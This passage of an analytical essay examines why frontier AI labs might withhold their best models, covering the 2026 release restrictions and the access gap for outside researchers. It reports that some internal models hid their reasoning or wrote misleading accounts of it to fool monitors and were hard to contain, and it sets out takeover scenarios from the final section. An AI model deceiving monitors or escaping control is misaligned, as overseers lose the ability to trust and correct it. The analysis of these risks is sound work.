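1. A lab's models speed up its research, so it improves faster than its rivals and gains a lead.
2. Once the lead is secure, no rival is likely to launch an equal model soon, so waiting costs the lab little.
3. The lab has a limited number of chips. As its models get better at research, each chip earns more doing research than serving customers.
4. Releasing the model would help rivals, who could distil it or use it to speed up their own research.

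Holding the model back therefore widens the lead, which strengthens the case for holding back the next model too.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled supports part of the first step. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Those redactions are an early sign of faster research leading to more secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It was protecting its methods rather than withholding a model, but a lab would have the same motive for keeping a model inside.

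Distillation may also be hard to stop through government policy. An open letter quoted by Willison (2026) defends it as a widely used technique and urges policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Anthropic did not sign it. If governments follow the letter's advice, labs will have to rely mostly on their own restrictions, the surest of which is not releasing the model.

The four steps change every term in the release-or-hold condition. The table adds hypothetical monthly figures for Tarn, the invented lab from earlier, at a time when its models do much of its research.

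| Term | Rivals close behind | Tarn well ahead | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from selling | $200 million | $250 million | A better model sells for more |
| Expected loss from being overtaken | $120 million | $20 million | The chance that a rival matches the model falls from 30% to 5% |
| Gain from exclusive use | $150 million | $400 million | The model does more of the research |
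| Cost of launching | $100 million | $150 million | The chips and staff needed for a launch are worth more in research |

With rivals close behind, Tarn still releases its model. Once it is well ahead, releasing is worth $270 million and waiting is worth $550 million, so it waits. It would release only if sales exceeded $530 million a month.

The expected loss covers only what Tarn could avoid losing by launching now, such as customers and publicity. It excludes the loss if a rival builds superintelligence first, because selling Tarn 5 this month would not prevent that. That loss would be far more than $400 million if the first lab gained an enormous advantage. A larger advantage would give Tarn more reason to put chips into research, but it would be a reason to launch only if sales paid for those chips.

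### Two versions of the argument

Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in 2025, expected labs to become less willing to sell access to their best systems. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. A lab that could automate their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and its revenue from selling access could soon look small compared with the value of that research. They also thought the first lab to build AI generally smarter than humans might gain an insurmountable advantage. Labs would then have reason to restrict competitors' access to their models and say less about their progress.

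Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic, but the economics they cite for it are a reason to sell. Training a model is expensive, while answering one more query costs a few cents, so the leader can quickly capture a large market. A lab wins this way by serving as many customers as possible. The case for secrecy depends on the other part of their argument, that using a model for research could be worth more than selling it.

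They acknowledged that their evidence was limited. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. Meta used a tool called TestGen-LLM only on its own platforms. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that labs can keep useful models to themselves, but not that they did so to gain a lead in automated research. OpenAI appears to have held back Voice Engine out of caution.

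In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the drawbacks of releasing a leading model will grow sharply while the benefits shrink. Preparing for a launch slows a lab's research because the lab has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with publicity and legal questions. It also has to train the model for work that customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as making animated videos and PowerPoint slides.

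Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI is probably a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each launch then threatened another group of workers, labs might fear a backlash from the public or the government. They could avoid it by using the models only for research. They would also expect to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more of their current AI.

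Releasing a model may add less to the cost of safeguards than this suggests. Patel himself argues that a lab must solve the same safety problems, and more, before it can trust a model to build its successor. If so, a careful lab would have to do much of the safety work even if it kept the model inside, and would save mainly on product development, publicity and legal work. A careless lab could skip that safety work for internal use.

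### How scarce are chips?

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the figures behind Patel's claim that labs are increasingly working for themselves. In a leaked letter, the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that roughly a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Even if customers' use had stayed flat, Anthropic's own use would have had to grow about 4.5-fold to reach that share. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

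The rise in internal use is the more informative figure, because labs have always spent heavily on training. Both figures are an investor's estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures meant to inform the public, one of which is how a lab allocates its computing power. If labs published this regularly, outsiders could see whether they were shifting chips from serving customers to research.

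There are other signs that chips are scarce. In May, Todd thought Anthropic was unlikely to sustain its first-quarter growth, an annual rate of 81-fold, because there wasn't enough computing power available. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter. That was nearly 30% of its revenue for the quarter, and it took the company from a $974 million profit in the previous quarter to a loss. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has also risen sharply.

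But a shortage of chips does not force a lab to withhold a model. The lab could charge customers as much as the chips would be worth in research, or cap how much each customer can use. Either would widen the access gap without lengthening the release lag. The lab would need another reason to withhold the model altogether, such as fear of helping rivals, or a price so high that hardly anyone would pay it.

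The shortage could also ease. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. However, a lab whose models can do research could probably use every extra chip.

### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers about what labs would do with AI that contributes meaningfully to building frontier models. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed and were interviewed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

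Seventeen of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether labs would release such systems, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release and six gave a more nuanced answer. Three of those six thought it would vary by company, since Meta, for example, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

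These results are compatible because 17 people predicted a trend, while ten predicted what labs would do with a particular kind of system. Someone who expects labs to sell weaker versions and keep the strongest could be among the 17 and still give a nuanced answer about release. But even if the 17 included everyone in the internal and nuanced groups, at least one other person among them must have expected public release or had no clear position on it. The paper gives no breakdown. The 17 of 25 result is evidence that many participants expected more secrecy, but not that they expected labs to stop selling research-capable models.

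The table shows how many interviews mentioned each reason.

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labs keep the systems internal | Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 |
| | Limited computing power | 10 |
| | Security, including fear of distillation or misuse | 6 |
| Labs release the systems | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| | Government intervention | 7 |
| | Business model and culture | 6 |
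| | Value to specialist customers | 4 |
| | Secrets will spread anyway | 3 |

A person could mention several reasons, including some for each outcome. Ten people mentioned financial pressure but only four expected public release, so at least six mentioned the pressure without expecting release. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, customers would have to pay ten times what the computing power cost to match its value in research.

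The study is better evidence of why researchers hold these views than of how common they are. Only 14% of those invited took part, and the sample was not random. Seven participants came from searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight from conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who have thought a lot about AI automating research may be more likely to expect it to change how labs behave. Even if the sample were random, a result of ten out of 20 would be consistent with a true share of researchers anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

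The sorting of participants' views adds more uncertainty. Field alone developed the categories of reasons, and Claude classified participants' positions on release. The team did not measure whether a second person would have categorised the reasons the same way.

The releases of 2026 partly test the predictions. Models that can help with AI research, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are already on public sale, which counts against the ten who expected labs to keep them internal. But Anthropic has not released the Claude model behind the Riemann proof. That fits the growing secrecy that the 17 participants expected, though the company may have other reasons for holding the model back.

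### Why a leader might keep releasing

A lab that stopped selling its newest models would need another way to pay for its chips. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo reports that the company has $895.4 billion in computing commitments, more than 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Its growth had also slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. New shareholders would probably expect a steady supply of products.

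A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought people overrate the chance that labs will keep their models secret. The founder argued that labs have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue grow. This reverses the argument about chips, because if sales pay for the chips that automated research needs, a lab that automates its research may need more customers.

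Some investors will back a company with nothing to sell. Stix and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence, which plans no product until it has built a safe superintelligence. But investors seem much less likely to cover hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments on that promise alone.

Customers also bring knowledge that labs lack. One lab researcher in the interview study saw "vast incentives" for labs to trade with the rest of the world, because labs know far less about other fields than about AI. A drug company may pay well for a model because it sees a profitable use that nobody at the lab would think of.

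If the lab didn't sell to these customers, its competitors would. In August, Cloutier and colleagues judged that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If a lab stopped improving its public models, they would soon be competing with much cheaper ones.

Releasing a model may also reduce the lab's research lead by less than the argument assumes. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that labs run their AI on roughly 10,000 times the computing power that members of the public have. Ordinary customers with the same model could not run nearly as many copies of it. But this advantage in computing power doesn't protect the lab from other frontier labs, which also have plenty of chips.

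Secrets are also hard to keep. Staff move between companies, talk to journalists and boast about what they have built. Claude Mythos Preview leaked before Anthropic announced it, and in November insiders told Mills about unreleased models that some staff consider too unsafe to release. But a leak about a model doesn't let outsiders use it. Leaks weaken the case for withholding a model only when rivals learn enough from them to catch up.

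A government might also force a lab to give others access to its best models. The lab researcher who saw "vast incentives" to trade also predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. Other participants expected gradual regulation, such as transparency rules, evaluations and mandatory access for government agencies. Officials would learn more about the model under these measures, but most outsiders still couldn't use it.

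In past cases, commercial pressure has usually led labs to release their models. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 within nine months, despite its early warnings. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses Anthropic of following the same routine by warning about a model, adding guardrails and selling it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public rather than Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 was about as capable for most purposes. Neither case shows what a lab would do if it were so far ahead that its customers had no better model to switch to.

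### Selling a weaker version

Most of these objections apply to a lab that stops selling new models, but a lab can also sell a weaker version and keep the stronger one. A PhD student in the interview study described how a lab could train a powerful base model, never release it, and use it to train cheaper models for customers. The lab would keep its revenue, need fewer chips to serve each customer, and leave rivals with only the weaker models to distil.

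A lab could instead sell a strong model with some abilities restricted. Patel suggests it might be sensible for public models to refuse to help with frontier machine-learning research. Customers could then still use the model for most jobs, and rivals would get less help building their own.

The weaker version still has to compete, so the size of Tarn's lead limits how much it can hold back without losing customers. Suppose Tarn's best internal model can handle four-day jobs, and the best model its rivals sell can handle two-day jobs. Tarn could sell one that handles two-and-a-half-day jobs and keep the rest of its lead. If a rival sold one that handled three-and-a-half-day jobs, Tarn would have to sell nearly the best it had.

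A large gap between the models labs have and the ones they sell could also open up without any lab being ahead. If Tarn and its rivals all had four-day models and all sold two-day ones, none would lose customers to the others. They might hold back their better models because research was a better use of their chips. But the arrangement would be fragile, because any lab short of money could win customers by releasing a better model.

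Outsiders would have trouble noticing either situation, since launches would continue and the public models would keep improving. A slowdown in public progress could mean that labs were holding more back or that research had become harder.

### Is any lab far enough ahead?

Scores for public models suggest that a lab that pulled ahead would not keep its best models inside. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, but OpenAI had matched it by the 26th (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). Anthropic had led alone for at most 17 days.

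Google was further behind. Its Argon model scored 166 in October, eight points below the November record, or about seven months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. But leading Google gives Anthropic and OpenAI little advantage while they are level with each other. Parekh puts annualised revenue at about $81 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI, so each has a strong competitor ready to take its customers.

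A model can lead in the skills that matter most for automating research without having the highest overall score. When Astra was first overall, it was ahead in mathematics but slightly behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering (164 to 167).

Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Using METR's chart of Anthropic's models, Brinton estimated in *If it's not safe for the public* that the company's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one between late February and late September 2026, on Anthropic's version of the index. If the two indexes have similar scales, five points is about four months of progress at the usual pace, or two months at double that pace. The capability gap as defined here would be smaller whenever another lab was selling a better model than Anthropic was.

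This is the closest thing to a measurement of the gap, but it covers only one lab. The two companies would also be level internally if OpenAI's internal models were equally far ahead of its public ones, but if they were much further ahead, OpenAI could have a large lead that no public score would show.

The past year makes a large lead for Anthropic less likely. If OpenAI had kept to Anthropic's old pace since October 2025, Anthropic's speed-up would have gained it about a year's worth of progress relative to OpenAI by late November 2026. Their public models were level, so OpenAI has probably sped up too, unless it started about a year ahead.

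A lab could still gain a secure lead quickly. If it began improving twice as fast as an equal rival, after six months the rival would be six months behind at its own pace. That lead would be long enough for the lab to hold back a model for as long as OpenAI held back GPT-4.

The leading lab would also have to know that it was ahead. It can test rivals' public models but not their internal ones, and Shlegeris warns that gossip between companies might stop just as progress speeds up. If rivals' secrecy leaves the lab unsure of its lead, it has a reason to keep releasing models.

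## How do safety and government restrictions widen the gap?

A lab may keep its best model from the public even when a rival is close behind, because it thinks the model is too dangerous to sell or because a government tells it to wait.

How much the public loses depends on how many labs a restriction covers. If only one lab holds back a model, the capability gap may hardly change, because customers can use a similar model from a rival. They lose that option if every lab has to hold back. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models while the two labs were nearly level in capability.

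### Mythos Preview goes to selected partners

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. On 7 April, the company announced the model and gave it to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, but decided against a general release. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and attackers could have used it to do the same.

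Anthropic made this decision voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it. The partners could also do less with the model than Anthropic's own staff, because their terms limited them to cybersecurity.

Roughly 200 firms, including Google, had access to Mythos through Glasswing by June, according to The Next Web (2026). Google's access is evidence that Anthropic held the model back mainly for safety, because a company trying to keep a model from competitors would be unlikely to give it to another frontier lab, even under restrictive terms.

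The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws just because they searched harder.

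### Fable 5 goes on sale for three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. In early Anthropic data reported by Fortune (2026), at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

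Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern on 12 June, the US government barred every foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did so using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

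The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, wherever they lived, but not their American colleagues. The foreign employees lost part of the usual advantage of working at a lab.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration code.

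The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains why a government might still worry. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards, so anyone who could easily bypass them would have much the same model as Mythos 5. But this would take a much broader bypass than the one Amazon found, and according to Anthropic, nobody had found one.

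Access returned in stages. The table follows Anthropic's own record.

| Date | Public | Selected partners |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 released | Mythos 5 released |
| 12 June | Fable 5 withdrawn | Mythos 5 withdrawn |
| 26 June | still no access | US government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | export controls lifted | export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Fable 5 available again worldwide | talks continue on access for other American and foreign partners |

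Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, according to an unnamed source cited by Reuters. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

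The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days. Those days don't count towards the model's release lag, which ended on 9 June. The loss of access probably had little effect on the capability gap for general work, because OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. People who depended on something Fable 5 did better had no equivalent substitute.

Fable 5 also came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

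### The government asks OpenAI to wait

OpenAI was affected next, before Fable 5 had returned. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order asking labs to offer the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days of review before release. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes a review before public release, while Reuters describes one before release to trusted partners. If Reuters is right, even selected outsiders could have to wait an extra month.

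The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

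OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with around 20 companies, by Axios' count in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected to the arrangement in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because that would keep the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

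OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI may therefore have spent some of those 13 days on work it would otherwise have skipped or done after launch.

The government's request was formally voluntary, but Anthropic had just lost two models to a binding order, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree to a short delay. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the word "voluntary" how much choice OpenAI had.

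### Reports of models too dangerous to release

By autumn, some of the pressure to hold models back came from labs' own employees. On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills, who drew on more than two dozen sources, also reported that both labs' much stronger internal models had made rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research.

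The sources said some of the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit from them through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

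An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covered training and its own use of models as well as release. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that much stronger models exist. But companies often decline to discuss unreleased products, so the lack of a denial doesn't confirm that such models exist.

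It is hard to tell how common the sources' views are. Mills does not say how many sources made each claim, or how many were current staff with direct access to the models. Alarmed people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who think the safeguards are adequate. Two dozen people could be a large share of those who have studied a particular model, or a tiny share of the two companies' employees.

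In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. This supports the report that senior staff are worried, but it reveals little about the size of the capability gap.

If the sources are right about both companies, a wide gap opened while neither had a clear public lead.

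### Anthropic pauses general releases

Six days after Mills's story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause lasts until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). It covers only general release, so Anthropic can still give new models to selected partners.

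Amodei announced two other measures, which affect the gap differently. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

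The pause on releases widens the gap if Anthropic's internal models keep improving. Delaying pretraining counteracts this because staff also have to wait longer for the next model. The 14-day rule briefly limits one way insiders can use a new model.

If Anthropic's internal models improve at twice the usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month release pause would add roughly seven points to the gap between its internal and public models. That would more than double the average gap of five points that Brinton estimated for most of 2026, assuming Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's version have similar scales.

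*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers keep the models they already have. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to other projects, including alignment. If this move slows internal progress, it will reduce the gap that the pause creates.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem alarmed. But one day's trading is little evidence of how they would react to a long pause, especially if the company lost customers because of it.

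*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for these measures and proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law could apply the same limits to Anthropic's rivals. Until one passes, those rivals can still release models during Anthropic's pause.

### Five causes of the access gap

Ending these restrictions would not give outsiders the same access as staff. The forum post *Model access for third-parties*, written in late June while Fable 5 was offline, lists five causes of the access gap in order of expected severity, most severe first: non-release, delay, safeguards, cost and usage limits, and lack of fine-tuning. The post is mainly about access for safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI go well, and sets aside the general public, governments and rival labs.

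The clearest example of non-release is Mythos Preview, which was never available to the public. Anthropic also used a "helpful only" version, without safeguards, for some of its risk tests. In the comments, the author gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale. Labs have since sold several newer models, including Fable 5.2. The author also thought it more likely than not that labs would never widely sell AI systems that outperform human researchers before reaching superintelligence. The releases so far do not test that prediction.

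**Delay.** The day before GPT-5.6 came out, the head of the design company MagicPath wrote that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). If internal testing began on 30 April, as the blog post *The OpenAI Trajectory* says, the public waited 70 days before release, and the government-requested preview accounts for only 13 of them. The forum post predicted that such delays would grow, because governments move slowly and stronger models need more vetting.

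The author guessed that safeguards would not matter much, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers, but several then complained in the comments. One wrote that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for their team's work on AI control, which develops ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it has bad aims. Fable 5 refused a wider range of the team's work than Opus 4.8 had.

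A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, used Fable 5 for about five days to review documents and think through strategy. The researcher had requests blocked "reasonably often", though the work had nothing to do with hacking. Another user was blocked after asking about a Forethought article's claim that the human brain is undertrained. Commenters suspected the biology filters but could only guess, since users cannot see which filter caused a refusal.

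These cases show why Anthropic's 95% figure can mislead. It is an average over all sessions, and researchers who study dangerous behaviour will trigger the classifiers far more often than people drafting emails. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. The cases don't show how often safeguards stop legitimate research, because people who met no refusals had less reason to comment.

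OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes under which their models refuse vetted security specialists less often, but one commenter knew of no equivalent for research on AI itself. Another commenter said that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, did not have access at the time to a version of Fable 5 without its strict filters on AI research. A METR staff member wrote that always working under those safeguards would seriously hamper METR's measurements of AI's ability to do research.

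**Cost and usage limits.** Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, small pieces of text that models process. That was twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic had planned to include the model in paid subscriptions until 22 June and then charge extra, probably because it lacked capacity. The shutdown cut this included access to three days. After the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits.

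At OpenAI, access also differs between customers. Free ChatGPT users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version, and cannot use Sol, the strongest. Individuals can get GPT-6 Pro only on the $100 and $200 plans. The forum post suggests that philanthropists could pay for safety researchers' use if labs charged no markup, but funding does not help if a lab has no spare chips.

Lab staff can fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own tasks, as Google did with the coding assistant it built for its engineers. An outsider who can't do this has to use the model as it is. The author doubted that this would hold outsiders back much, since a model tuned for a lab's work should also be good at most other work. One commenter distinguished using a model from studying it, since a researcher who wants to know whether a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive has to be able to train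 it.

This kind of access used to be easier to get. One commenter said that around 2023, outside researchers could get the base version of GPT-4 by sending OpenAI a Slack message. Another thought that similar access to an unreleased model might now require government approval.

The same commenter who distinguished use from study was somewhat hopeful about fine-tuning, reasoning that as models grow more capable, labs will want to depend less on trusting every employee. They will therefore need tools that stay safe even when someone tries to misuse them, and they could offer the same tools to outsiders at little extra cost. The commenter also warned that a lab might restrict its best models to an ever smaller group of its own staff, which would leave many insiders facing the same gap as outsiders.

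### Regional delays

How long people wait for a model can also depend on where they live. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, GovAI compared the availability of 375 releases in the EU and UK with that in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

They found 68 cases in which a model arrived late or not at all, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as too few chips, poor support for local languages or an unfinished product. In the EU, 11% of releases were late or missing, compared with 7% in the UK. Those shares are roughly 41 and 26 cases, which together nearly equal the total of 68, so the total appears to count a model twice if it was late or missing in both places.

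Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory barrier, especially rules on training with personal data. The data contain no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays, but its rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025 and were not yet enforceable when the data ended in May 2026. These explanations are uncertain because outsiders rarely see a company's reasons, and a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may blame regulators.

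The delays mostly affected models that were not the best available. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although European developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta's releases were affected most, with about 26% late or missing in the EU.

This gap is separate from the one between a lab's staff and the public, because GovAI counts from the day Americans get a model, and staff may have been using it for months by then. Europeans wait through both delays. If Tarn used a model internally for three months before its American launch, and Europe got it 71 days after that launch, Europeans would be more than five months behind Tarn's staff, but GovAI would record only the 71 days.

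In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the data reached the EU or UK late, although labs gave some models, including Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation. The June order against Anthropic fits that view because it explicitly barred foreigners, although Americans lost access too.

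## Is it safer to keep the strongest models inside the lab?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous to release. Withholding a model protects people from criminals who would use it, but protects them much less if the danger comes from the model itself or from the company that controls it.

### The case for holding back

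Once a lab releases a model, anyone can ask it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Safeguards will block most of these requests, but a determined user can keep trying new wordings. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises labs for concentrating on tests before release, but accepts that such tests can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime and the wide spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

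Delay also gives defenders time. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, fix them and get people to install the fixes. AI Frontiers suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms repair software with the newest models before attackers have anything as good. The buffer is useful only if the lab shares the model with defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

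Release also helps competitors, who can distil the model or use it in their own research. This is a safety problem if the leading lab would otherwise have used its lead to be careful.

### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worries that well-meant delays may be doing harm. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, he considers two catastrophes. In one, an AI takes over the world in pursuit of goals that no human has. In the other, it does so on behalf of one person or a small group. His argument has four steps:

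1. A lab deploys a new AI internally. The AI can do AI research on its own, and the lab uses it to build a more capable successor.
2. The lab releases the successor. If the successor is able to take over and wants to, it does. If not, the lab uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.
3. The takeover comes after a public release, so release looks like the moment to guard. But the successor's goals depend on those of the internal AI that built it. If that AI had the wrong goals, intervening at release will probably be too late.
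4. Delaying only the release therefore leaves the dangerous step in place. Meanwhile society learns less about what AI can do and has less time to react.

*AI 2027* illustrates the timing. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a successor with the wrong goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, but people would have had to intervene before the end of 2027. The scenario is fiction, so it clarifies the argument but isn't evidence for it.

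Lifland thinks a lab's plan never to release a model capable of taking over is very unlikely to work. The model might appear safe, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. It would be so useful that competition between companies or countries would push the lab to release it. It might also escape, or someone might steal it and use it elsewhere.

He tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal deployment. A commenter on the post thought he was still too focused on released models, because a takeover from inside a lab seemed much more likely. Lifland thinks a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a lab than after release.

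The argument supports guarding internal deployment more than it supports releasing models sooner. If a faulty model helps build its successor, the successor can inherit the fault whether or not the public has access to the first model. Earlier release helps only if outsiders notice the fault, or if what they see worries them enough to make the lab slow down. But if a model could convince its developers that it was safe, it could probably convince its users too.

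The danger also depends on how much of the research is done by AI. Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding, though it might be able to soon. As long as people choose the training data and check the results, they have a chance to catch a fault that a new model inherits from an older one.

### What Lifland concedes

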